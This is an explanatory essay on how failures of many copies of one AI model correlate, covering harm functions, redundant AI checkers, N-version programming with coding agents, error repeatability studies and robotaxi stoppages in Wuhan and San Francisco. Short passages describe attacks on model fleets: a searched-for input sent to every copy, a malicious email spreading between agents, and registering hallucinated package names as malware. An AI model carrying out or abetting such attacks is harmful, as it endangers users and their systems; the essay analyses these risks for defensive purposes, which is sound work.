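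Kalinich's thousand claims add up to the same amount whether they arrive in one week or over fifty years. The harm becomes superadditive when an insurer runs out of capital and can't pay, or when insurers stop offering cover to people who had nothing to do with the event. AIUC's study cites the aftermath of the September 11, 2001 attacks as a precedent for the withdrawal of cover. Insured losses of more than $40 billion led insurers to restrict terrorism cover until governments provided a backstop. The industry might well have paid the same $40 billion out of premiums if the losses had come a little at a time.

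For the insurer's shareholders, by contrast, losses level off as claims mount, because they can't lose more than they invested. Once the company is insolvent, policyholders bear the loss from further claims. The people who decide how much correlated risk to accept may therefore have less to lose from each additional failure than their customers do.

### When joint failure does less harm

The clearest example of subadditive harm, which shrinks when incidents coincide, is the loss of a secret. Suppose all 10,000 copies hold the company's price list for the next morning, and a leak costs $1 million however many copies leak it. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the list each day, the expected-harm score is ten leaks at $1 million each, or $10 million a day. If the copies fail independently, at least one leaks the list almost every day, and the expected loss is about $1 million a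 day, a tenth of the score. If they always fail together, the expected loss is $1,000 a day, and the score is 10,000 times too high.

In this case correlation lowers the company's expected loss, because only the chance of at least one leak matters, and that chance falls when the same number of failures occur on fewer days. The fleet whose failure rate drifts has no incidents on 63 days in 100, so it loses about $370,000 a day on average, compared with $1 million for independent copies. The fleet that has the same correlation, but gets it from rare days when every copy fails, still loses almost $1 million a day, because its ordinary days are nearly as bad as those of independent copies.

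The convexity theorem also holds in reverse. If each further incident adds no more harm than the one before, expected harm is smallest when all the copies fail together. If each further incident adds more harm than the last at first, but less later on, neither version of the theorem applies.

Ordinary failures can also do less harm in some ways when they happen together. Engineers who trace a joint failure to a faulty update can repair every copy with one fix, whereas 10,000 unrelated faults need 10,000 investigations. People also notice a joint failure sooner. If every copy of a benefits agent rejects every claim on Monday morning, the office will notice by lunchtime. If each copy wrongly rejects one claim in a thousand, spread over the year, each claimant may take the rejection for bad luck or a correct decision, and the fault can last for years.

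A single incident can include both kinds of harm. When copies leak the same customer records, secrecy is lost only once, but calls from worried customers arrive together and overload the support staff. An analyst has to split the severity into parts and decide whether each grows faster or slower than the number of incidents.

### One accident with a thousand deaths

Whether one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that each kill one depends in large part on facts. A large accident may overwhelm hospitals or destroy a town, and an analyst can include those consequences in the harm function. The remaining moral question is whether the same number of deaths is worse when they happen together, if nothing else differs. Any extra weight for an accident's size should not count the overwhelmed hospitals a second time.

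In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) define catastrophe aversion as a preference for the narrower spread of deaths when the expected number is the same. Catastrophe acceptance is the opposite preference, and someone who is catastrophe neutral is indifferent to the spread. An expected-harm score is catastrophe neutral, and so is standard cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies expected deaths by a fixed value per life. The US Environmental Protection Agency used a value of about $8 million when Rheinberger and Treich wrote.

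It can seem better or worse for people to face a risk together. The US President and Vice President don't fly together, so that one crash can't kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1968 that a family of four who must fly, and who know that one of four aircraft is defective, should all take the same one. Each member has the same chance of surviving either way, and flying together almost removes the chance that some will be left to mourn the others. Both judgements are about consequences, a country without a leader in one case and bereavement in the other.

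The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's case for giving large disasters extra weight also depends on their consequences. He compares a certain loss of 200 lives with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million, which has the same expected number of deaths. He would deal with the rare disaster first, because he thinks losing two-thirds of the US population would do society far more than a million times the harm of losing 200 people. This claim of superadditive harm is plausible, but it gives no reason to treat one accident with 200 deaths as worse than 200 separate deaths.

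To isolate the moral question, Rheinberger and Treich imagine two people whose survival depends on a coin toss. In the first case, either both live or both die. In the second, the coin determines which one dies. In both cases, each person has an even chance of survival and the expected number of deaths is one. A catastrophe-averse planner would pay to replace the first case with the second, even though both people would bear the cost and neither would be safer.

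This is a strong argument for neutrality. It rests on the Pareto principle, that society shouldn't choose an option if everyone affected would be better off, in their own judgment, with another. A defender of catastrophe aversion can reply that, besides each person's chances, a planner may care about the pattern of deaths, which those chances don't reveal. But someone who prefers the shared fate because it leaves the two people equal in the end can give the same reply, so rejecting the Pareto argument doesn't establish that large accidents deserve extra weight.

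Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that avoiding catastrophes also conflicts with sharing risk equally. If two people have independent chances of death p₁ and p₂, the chance that both die is p₁p₂, and the chance that exactly one dies is p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂. Making the risks more equal while keeping their sum fixed increases p₁p₂, so it becomes more likely that both die, more likely that neither does, and less likely that exactly one does. Preferring equal risks therefore means preferring a wider spread in the number of deaths. For example, if one person faces certain death and the other no risk, exactly one dies, but if each has an even chance of dying, there is a one-in-four chance that both die.

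Keeney's argument depends on two premises: that the individual risks are independent, and that society should judge outcomes only by the number of deaths. According to *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*, the philosopher John Broome objected that the second premise ignores how fairly the risk is shared before the outcome is known. It treats the certain death of one named person as equal to a lottery in which one of two people dies, although the lottery seems fairer.

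The independence premise matters more for copies of one model. Keeney's conflict between equal risks and fewer catastrophes arises when a policy moves risk from one person to another. A company that makes its copies fail separately instead of together changes the correlation between failures but not each customer's own risk, so it can have fewer catastrophes while keeping risks equal. However, it gives up the shared fate that Schelling recommended to the family.

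Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, psychologists who study how people judge risk, argued in 1984 against weighting accidents by any function of the number of deaths. They held that an accident affects society largely through what it signals about future accidents. A small failure in a poorly understood technology can damage trust and policy more than a large train crash, so they wanted analysts to model those consequences directly. The argument fits copies of one model well, since a harmless incident in one copy is evidence of the same fault in all the others. A practical objection is that public reactions are hard to predict and sometimes mistaken, and it is unclear how far a regulator should defer to mistaken ones.

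Surveys lend little support to catastrophe aversion. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate from studies of decisions about other people's lives, 13 point to catastrophe acceptance, three to aversion, and three are mixed. One study asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents. 67% thought the separate accidents were worse, and 20% thought the single accident was. In a survey about road deaths, people's choices implied that harm grows with the number of deaths raised to the power 0.84, so one accident with 1,000 deaths would count for about as much as 330 accidents with one death each.

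One contrary result comes from Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), who asked whether it would be better to sacrifice one unidentified person out of 100 or to expose all 100 to independent risks of 1 in 100. Of the 118 people asked, 100 chose the sacrifice, which ensures that no more than one person dies. When other researchers repeated the question, 42 out of 53 people chose to share the risk.

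Many of the answers in favour of acceptance may reflect a concern for fairness. In one problem, a health officer has enough serum to give 100 islanders a small dose each, or to give 50 of them a double dose and the rest nothing. The expected number of deaths is ten either way, but the actual number varies slightly more with equal doses. All but one of 53 people chose equal doses, and their views on which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly. They probably did not prefer a greater chance of many deaths at once. Making copies fail separately doesn't make people's risks less equal, so a regulator can learn little about fleets of AI agents from such answers.

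The other evidence is also limited because the choices are hypothetical, most involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, and the wording can reverse the result. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, 78% preferred the gamble when the question described deaths, and 72% preferred the certain outcome when it described lives saved. People also respond less to each additional death as the total grows, which looks more like a failure of imagination than a moral principle. Some respondents in the road study said that officials were accountable for many small accidents, but that rare large ones were random. That reasoning may not apply to a faulty update sent to every copy of a model, because somebody decided to send it.

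Some European regulators weight accidents by size anyway. They limit how often accidents above a given number of deaths may happen, and the limit gets stricter as the number rises. Under a neutral limit, which has an exponent of 1, accidents that kill at least 1,000 people must be 1,000 times rarer than accidents that kill at least one. With an exponent of 2, they must be a million times rarer. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have no good theoretical foundation. The choice of exponent matters a great deal. If a regulator scored harm as the square of the number of deaths, one accident with 1,000 deaths would count 1,000 times as much as 1,000 accidents with one death each, a far larger adjustment than the fivefold one for the overworked repair crews.

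## How many copies must fail before disaster follows

Some disasters happen only once a certain number of copies have failed on the same day, and further failures add little. Copies failing together is the least dangerous pattern if one failure is enough, as with a leaked secret, and the most dangerous if every copy must fail. For thresholds in between, the convexity theorem doesn't determine which pattern is more dangerous, so one has to calculate the chance of reaching the threshold.

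In the running example, 10,000 copies each fail on one day in 1,000. If one failure is enough for disaster, it is almost certain on any given day with independent copies, but has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if all the copies fail together. If 100 copies must fail on the same day, the probability is less than 1 in 10⁶² for independent copies and still 1 in 1,000 for copies that fail together. Independent copies are more dangerous when a disaster needs 21 or fewer failures, and less dangerous when it needs more.

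An attacker who wants the password to a company's network needs only one copy to reveal it. Overloading an electricity grid would more likely take many copies failing at once. Grid operators keep enough generation in reserve to cover the sudden loss of a large power station, so nobody would notice if one agent started charging a depot's electric vans at the wrong moment. If agents at hundreds of large depots did it in the same second, the reserve might not be enough.

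The two fleets with a correlation of 0.01 complicate the picture.

| Pattern of failures | Days when at least 1 copy fails | Days when at least 100 fail | Days when all 10,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies fail independently | Almost all | Practically none | Practically none |
| Failure rate drifts from day to day | 37 in 100 | 1 in 40 | Practically none |
| Independent, with a rare failure of every copy | Almost all | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
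| All copies always fail together | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The fleet whose failure rate drifts reaches 100 failures about 25 times as often as the fleet whose copies always fail together. When all 10,000 copies fail at once, there are far more failures than the 100 needed, so such days must be rarer to keep the same average. With an average of ten failures a day, at most one day in ten can have 100 or more. The worst case is a fleet in which exactly 100 copies fail on one day in ten and none fail on the others, which gives a correlation of only about 0.009. So for a disaster that needs 100 failures, a per-copy failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is compatible with any daily probability from zero to one in ten.

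### When every check must fail

Redundancy raises the number of failures required for a disaster. Suppose three AI checkers read every request to a model, any one of them can block a request, and each misses 5% of the harmful ones. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.05³ of the harmful requests, or 0.0125%. If they are identical and always miss the same requests, all three miss 5%, which is 400 times as many, so the second and third checkers add nothing.

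Independent checkers do worse than identical ones if a request is blocked only when all three object, because a single miss then lets it through. Independent checkers miss 14.3% of the harmful requests under this rule, while identical ones still miss 5%. Independent checkers also raise more false alarms when any one checker can block a request. If each wrongly objects to 5% of harmless requests, three independent checkers block 14.3% of them and three identical checkers block 5%. Under that second rule, a company that replaces identical checkers with independent ones will catch more harmful requests but also annoy more of its customers.

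The number of failures needed for a disaster also depends on whether the system can stop safely. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe a railway signalling system near Gothenburg that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. One faulty program could delay a train, but a wrong green light required both to fail in the same way. The Airbus A310's flaps similarly disconnected if two programs disagreed for too long, because the crew could land without them. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, assumed instead that nothing could take over from a critical system that had stopped. In a two-program system with no safe way to stop, a single failure is enough, because any disagreement between the programs is a disaster.

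### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers call a joint failure of redundant parts a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* traces the first guideline on modelling such failures to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. The simplest model in use is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each part's failures comes from a shared cause and the rest are independent. In this model, the shared cause always makes every part in the group fail, according to *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a PTC software manual.

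If two safety channels each fail 1% of the time and β = 0.1, the shared cause makes both fail 0.1% of the time. Each channel also fails independently 0.9% of the time, and these failures coincide 0.0081% of the time (0.009²). Both channels therefore fail together about 0.108% of the time, roughly eleven times the 0.01% an engineer would get by assuming independence.

Almost all of the 0.108% risk comes from the shared cause. Adding a third channel of the same kind lowers it only to 0.1001%, whereas if the channels were independent, a third would cut the risk from 0.01% to 0.0001%. Adding more channels can never bring the risk below β times the failure rate of one channel, but halving β nearly halves the risk.

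If these two channels controlled the Gothenburg signals, and two failing programs always gave the same wrong answer, the shared cause would make dangerous failures eleven times as frequent. It would also reduce needless red lights from 1.98% of decisions to 1.78%, because some failures that would have caused a disagreement would happen together instead.

For small failure rates, β nearly equals the correlation ρ (0.099 in this example). The fleet in the table with a rare failure of every copy is a beta-factor model with β = 0.01. The beta-factor model suits two or three safety channels, but it probably doesn't suit a fleet of thousands. It assumes that a shared cause makes every copy fail, so it leaves out days when a shared cause makes only 2% of them fail, which are the days that matter in the fleet whose failure rate drifts.

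According to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance on performance deficiencies at US nuclear plants, the increased potential for common-cause failure often contributes substantially to how serious a deficiency is. But in a report on its own risk models, the NRC acknowledges that uncertainties, including in how analysts group similar components, could lead them to overestimate this potential and distort decisions.

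For digital control systems, NRC staff rely less on estimating a probability. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) lists "identical copies of software" among the features that can make redundant parts of a reactor's control system fail together. All the usual testing can miss a design defect that an unusual condition later triggers in every copy. Because traditional design analysis can't predict how often this will happen, reviewers examine the consequences. They assume that the software fails during an accident and check whether the rest of the plant can cope. They also consider what happens if the software starts a safety system when it isn't needed. A method exists for scoring how diverse a set of control systems is, but the NRC warns reviewers not to rely on it alone because nobody has benchmarked it.

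This approach avoids estimating β, which would be little more than a guess for a new AI model, but it doesn't produce a number to use in an expected-harm score.

### Programs written separately

One remedy for faults shared by copies of a program is N-version programming, in which several teams write the program separately and the outputs are put to a vote. Eckhardt and Lee showed that the versions' failures are not fully independent, even if the teams never communicate.

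Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on input x. For two programs chosen at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average failure rate. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. If some inputs are harder than others, a failure by one program is evidence that the input was hard, and so makes a failure by the other more likely. They compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If each condition is equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, instead of the 25% that independence would give.

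The coins are nearly independent, but voting systems can be far more sensitive to small correlations. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. The average failure rate is about 1 in 5,000, and the correlation between two programs' failures is about 0.03. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would make them more than 100,000 times rarer, but in this example it makes them only about 100 times rarer because some inputs are harder than others. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

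Voting can make failure more likely. On an input where 60% of programs would fail, a vote among three fails 65% of the time, and with enough programs it fails almost every time. A vote fails when at least half the programs fail, so adding programs helps on inputs where most of them are right and hurts on the others. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which seven programs do better than five or nine. For copies of one model that all receive the same input, θ is the share of copies that fail on it. If the copies always give the same answer, θ is 0 or 1, and a vote is no better than a single copy.

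In 1986, Knight and Leveson published an experiment testing whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million more.

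Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 127 if they had failed independently, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. On two tests, eight programs failed. Many of the joint failures involved programs from different universities.

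Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Knight and Leveson concluded that the programs' failures were not independent for this problem, but they said explicitly that this did not make N-version programming useless. Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent the method, replied that a stricter version of it would have removed most of the faults before the tests. That is possible, but the remaining faults could still have been shared.

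Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They asked for 69 programs, using 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs used the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

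Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per program to 131 per group of three deciding by majority. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful for coding agents. Their counts fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 tests. A group of three would then fail on those tests whenever it included at least two of the 18, as about 31% of all possible groups do, which gives an average of 131 failures per group. The average for single programs on those tests would be about 157. This suggests that voting reduced the shared failures only from about 157 to 131 but removed nearly all of the others, most of which came from one very poor program.

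In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from twelve models on 224 programming problems. When all the programs came from the same model, voting in groups of three achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would allow, and voting in groups of five achieved 24%. Mixing models raised the figure to 44%, but no combination was more reliable than the best single model. Most of the models were small or old by current standards, and stronger ones may share fewer mistakes. The result is still a reason to measure how reliable the best model is alone before paying for five votes.

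### A claim that voting tolerates correlation

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, are much more optimistic. Their system splits a task into small steps and has at least five AI agents attempt each one. It groups answers with the same meaning, picks the largest group, and adds up to eight more agents if the vote is too divided. The system is designed to meet the Six Sigma manufacturing standard, which allows 3.4 defects per million. They calculate that 13 agents can meet this standard even if each is wrong 5% of the time, and that 11 agents could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99.

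The second claim contradicts their own theorem, which says that for agents with error rate p and correlation ρ,

error of the vote ≤ (1 − ρ) × (error if independent) + ρp.

In the proof, the agents are all right or all wrong together with probability ρ, and are otherwise independent. When they are right or wrong together, voting changes nothing and the error rate is p, the same as for a single agent. The overall error rate is therefore at least ρp. At p = 5% and ρ = 0.5, that is 2.5%, which is half the error rate of a single agent but more than 7,000 times the Six Sigma limit. At ρ = 0.99 it is 4.95%, so voting is barely better than using a single agent.

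The figure of 0.99 seems to come from an algebra error. Solving the theorem for the largest tolerable ρ gives about 0.00005 with 13 agents. Patel and colleagues' printed formula instead gives 1 − ρ, which is the share of cases in which the agents must be independent. With 11 agents, even complete independence leaves 5.8 errors per million, so no value of ρ would be tolerable.

The theorem is also stated too broadly, because its proof covers only one kind of correlation between failures. Suppose that on 8.3% of tasks exactly three of five agents, chosen at random, give the same wrong answer, and that on all other tasks all five are right. Each agent is wrong 5% of the time, and the correlation is about 0.47. By the theorem, the majority vote should be wrong on at most 2.4% of tasks, but it is wrong on 8.3%, more often than a single agent. As with the disaster that needs 100 failures, a shared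 cause does the most damage when it makes just enough agents fail to produce the bad outcome.

Patel and colleagues report correlations of 0.42 between agents that use the same model, 0.18 when they vary how randomly the model picks its words, and 0.08 between different families of models. Even at 0.08, their theorem allows an error rate of about 0.4%, more than 1,000 times the Six Sigma limit. They nevertheless report exactly 3.4 defects per million for their system. An appendix explains that this number follows from the formula for independent agents, so it does not show that the system achieved such a rate in use. (For 13 agents, the formula in fact gives about one error per million.)

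An error rate of 0.4% would still be a large improvement on 5%, and it may be enough for sorting customer complaints. Patel and colleagues also accept that voting can't correct an error that all the agents share. Their system calls in more agents as a safeguard only when the agents disagree, so if all five give the same wrong answer, it counts a unanimous vote and moves on to the next step.

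## Why copies of one model fail together

Copies in a fleet fail together only when many of them share a weakness and a trigger for it reaches many of them in the same period. For example, five agents with the same weakness may all give the same wrong answer if someone asks them the same question. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they share their weaknesses from the start. Whether they also share the trigger depends on where and how people use them.

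Two hypothetical models have the same per-copy failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and each copy does one task a day. The consistent model always fails on the same 0.1% of inputs and never on others. The erratic model fails on 0.1% of runs, regardless of the input.

If 10,000 copies of each model all receive the same input each day, the erratic model produces about ten incidents daily. The consistent model produces none on 999 days out of 1,000, but on the remaining day all 10,000 copies fail.

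### The correlation between two copies

Let q be the share of runs that fail on a given input. Averaged over all inputs, q equals the per-copy failure rate p. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and each copy makes its own random choices, so Eckhardt and Lee's result for separately written programs carries over to repeated runs. Two copies that get the same input both fail with probability E[q²], averaged over inputs, which exceeds p² by the variance of q. Dividing that excess by the variance of a single copy's failure gives the correlation:

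ρ = (E[q²] − p²) / (p(1 − p)) = Var(q) / (p(1 − p)).

For the consistent model, q is 1 on 0.1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, so E[q²] = p and ρ = 1. For the erratic model, q is the same on every input, so its variance is zero and ρ = 0.

If one copy fails on a task, the chance that a second copy also fails on it is p + ρ(1 − p), where p is each copy's failure rate and ρ is the correlation between their failures. When failures are rare, this is close to ρ. A correlation of 0.5 therefore means about half of the failures would happen again if another copy tried the same task.

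If the copies' inputs are instead independent, each copy of the consistent model still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving an input it fails on, but the chance that two given copies both do so on the same day is p × p. The correlation between their failures is 0, and the fleet has about ten incidents a day, like the fleet of the erratic model.

Most fleets fall somewhere in between. If two copies get the same input on a share s of days and unrelated inputs on the others, then

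ρ = s × Var(q) / (p(1 − p)).

If copies of the consistent model share an input on one day in a hundred, ρ is 0.01, which was enough to make the standard deviation of the daily loss ten times larger. The company can reduce the correlation by making errors less repeatable or inputs less alike.

Different inputs can trigger the same fault. Copies of a scheduling agent that mishandles leap years will fail in every office on February 29, even though each office has a different calendar. In the general version of the formula, the covariance between the two copies' failure rates replaces Var(q). An "input" then has to include everything that affects the chance of failure, such as the date and whether the network is working.

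### Where shared causes come from

A fault in the weights can go unnoticed for months if few copies receive the inputs that trigger it. But a faulty update can raise the failure rate across all kinds of tasks at once, so copies can fail together even when their inputs are unrelated.

Companies also give their copies standing instructions, known as a system prompt, and tools such as a search engine or a payment system. If a bank's system prompt contains the wrong interest rate, every copy at the bank will quote it, but copies of the same model at a hospital will be unaffected. Failures will therefore usually be more correlated between two copies at the same company than between two copies at different companies.

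Whether copies fail together can depend more on the infrastructure they share than on the model. When a data centre loses power, every model running there stops, while copies of those models in other data centres keep working. People who rely on the stopped copies may come to harm even though the copies made no mistakes, depending on what the copies were doing when they stopped.

A single event, such as a storm or a market crash, can send unusual inputs to many copies at once. Testers may have seen few such inputs, so the failure rate they measured in ordinary conditions can be too low just when the copies' inputs are most alike.

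An attacker can search for an unusual input that makes the model fail, then send it to every copy. Trying inputs at random on the consistent model takes about 1,000 attempts on average to find one that works. Sending that input to all 10,000 copies makes them all fail. The search doesn't help against the erratic model, because every input is equally likely to make it fail, and sending any one of them to all its copies causes about ten failures.

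If such an attack happens on one day in a hundred, the consistent model averages about 110 incidents a day, while the erratic model still averages ten. An expected-harm score based on ordinary inputs is then too low by a factor of 11 for the consistent model, even if total harm is exactly the sum of the individual harms.

Failures can also spread directly from one copy to another. Suppose a malicious email makes one agent forward it to three colleagues' agents, which run the same model. If ρ is 0.5 for copies that read the same email, the first failure causes about 1.5 more on average. In Nagaraj and Lee's contagion model, an average above 1 can start an outbreak that reaches most of the fleet. With the erratic model, the first failure causes an average of only 0.003 more. Real agents also see their own instructions and earlier messages alongside the email, which may make some less likely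 to repeat the mistake.

### How repeatable one model's errors are

Real models lie between the consistent model and the erratic one. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, questions from six benchmarks 50 times each, then randomly split the answers to each question into two halves of 25. The success rates in the two halves had a rank correlation of at least 0.85 on every benchmark, so questions that were hard in one half were nearly always hard in the other. Differences in q between questions are therefore not just luck.

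*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on much stronger models. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they answered every variant correctly on every repeat in 85.8% of families.

To pass a family, a model must answer all four variants correctly on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pass 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The five models did much better because their errors were concentrated in a few families. If failure rates follow a beta distribution across families, a pass rate of 85.8% implies a correlation of about 0.3 between two tries in the same family.

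A correlation of 0.3 is well short of 1, and none of the five models failed every attempt at any family. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the correlation could be higher or lower on everyday work.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), a study of invented software packages, found more repetition, though in older models. Programmers build software from ready-made packages that they download from public registries, and language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. The study collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models and found 205,474 different invented names.

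The researchers then reran prompts that had produced an invented name (500 prompts, ten times each, according to the security company Socket). *Package Hallucinations* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that about 45% of the names came back every time (Socket says 43%) and about 40% never did. The remaining 15% came back in some runs. Whatever the pattern among that 15%, one further run repeated an invented name roughly half the time, so ρ was about 0.5 for copies that received the same prompt.

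The split between invented names that always recur and those that never do also affects how many copies fail on the worst days. Suppose one model always fails on 0.05% of inputs and fails at random on 0.05% of runs on the rest, while another fails half the time on 0.2% of inputs and never on the rest. Both have an average failure rate (p) of 0.001 and a correlation between copies (ρ) of about 0.5. If 10,000 copies of each model all receive the same input on a given day, and the input changes daily, every copy of the first model fails together about once in 2,000 days, while about half the copies of the second fail together about once in 500 days. The pattern of invented names looks more like the first model.

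An attacker who notices that a model keeps inventing the same package name can register that name and publish malware under it. Anyone whose model then recommends the package may install the malware. The attack is worth doing only if the name recurs, since a name that a model invents once will attract no further victims.

So far, attackers seem to register invented package names only rarely. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. A search of this size costs an attacker about $1,160, yet people registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months. Churilov accidentally made some of the names public, but people registered those no faster than the names he kept private. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware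 that the registries removed, and someone registered one more with malware after the test. Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so his results don't show whether newer models repeat invented names less often.

Longer tasks seem to make errors less repeatable. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study with co-authors at Anthropic, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran each task at least 30 times and split the error into a consistent part and a random part. They tested models including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on tasks ranging from science questions to repairing software. The random share of a model's error grew as it reasoned longer or took more actions.

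For the software repairs, Hägele and colleagues recorded whether the code passed each of several automatic checks and measured the squared distance from a perfect score. If a check fails in a share q of runs, its average error is q, of which q² is consistent and q(1 − q) is random. Let c be the random share of the total error. Substituting into the formula for two copies with the same task gives

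ρ = 1 − c/(1 − p).

Copies' failures are therefore less correlated when a larger share of their errors is random. Copies that spend days on a complicated project may fail together less often than copies that answer short questions, even if they fail more often overall. In the same study, larger versions of one model family made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger versions' errors were more random, though that trend was noisy.

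Hägele and colleagues also averaged the answers from groups of up to 32 runs of o4-mini. The random part of the error fell in proportion to group size, while the consistent part did not change. Similarly, adding copies to a fleet dilutes only the part of the risk that the copies don't share.

The result is limited to tasks with clear right answers, where Hägele and colleagues believed that training had not rewarded the wrong thing. They worry that if developers do reward the wrong thing, consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve. Some of the variation they count as random comes from placing different worked examples before the science questions, so copies with identical prompts would probably agree more.

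The estimates of 0.3 and 0.5 are for copies that receive the same or nearly the same input. Patel and colleagues' figure for agents that use one model, 0.42, lies between them. If similar values hold for a fleet of 10,000 copies, and any two of them share an input 1% of the time, ρ is between 0.003 and 0.005. The standard deviation of the daily loss would then be about six or seven times as large as with independent copies. The 1% is an assumption, and the true share will differ greatly between, say, a fleet of taxis in one city and a writing assistant with users worldwide.

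### Taxis that stopped in Wuhan

Robotaxis are a good test of these ideas because each car runs a copy of the same driving software and many cars work in the same streets. On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. Traffic police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, and some passengers were stuck for up to 90 minutes (Spooky, *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*, 2026).

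After a first assessment, the police attributed the stoppage to a system fault and said that the passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports the police notice and adds that Baidu had not published the cause by early September. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu also gives the number of cars as 100 or more.

The available accounts suggest that the problem was in the support systems. A customer-service worker told one passenger that the network had failed. According to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and followed a safety rule that required them to stop where they were. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily also thought that a safety check had stopped the cars, but neither account is official.

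If a lost connection made the cars stop, the driving model may have made no error. The shared weakness would be a rule that left cars standing in live lanes. Stopping is reasonable for one car that has lost its connection, since other drivers can go round it. But when a hundred cars stopped on the city's main roads, they caused heavy congestion and, according to 凤凰网, several rear-end collisions.

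Baidu reported for the second quarter of 2026 that its cars had covered more than 240 million kilometres with nobody at the wheel. Over that distance, 100 stoppages amount to one every 2.4 million kilometres. At that rate, someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would average one every 160 years. The police recorded no injuries, so the injury rate per kilometre did not rise.

In November, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Even if he is right about crashes, the figure doesn't measure how many cars can stop on the same evening.

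The day after the cars stopped, Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan. Users could not order its cars again until August, when a limited service returned to the outer districts. China also suspended authorisations for robotaxis for several months, as San Vicente reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). A hundred separate breakdowns over a year would probably not have led to either suspension. That makes the harm superadditive, although much of it came from the government's reaction.

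### Waymo's cars in a power cut

In San Francisco, the shared trigger came from outside Waymo, the robotaxi company. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo had hundreds of cars in the city and paused its service that day.

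Waymo's cars correctly treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally they also ask the company's remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that, by the company's count, its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark lights on the day of the power failure. But according to a company statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, requests for confirmation came in faster than it could answer them. Waymo then told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

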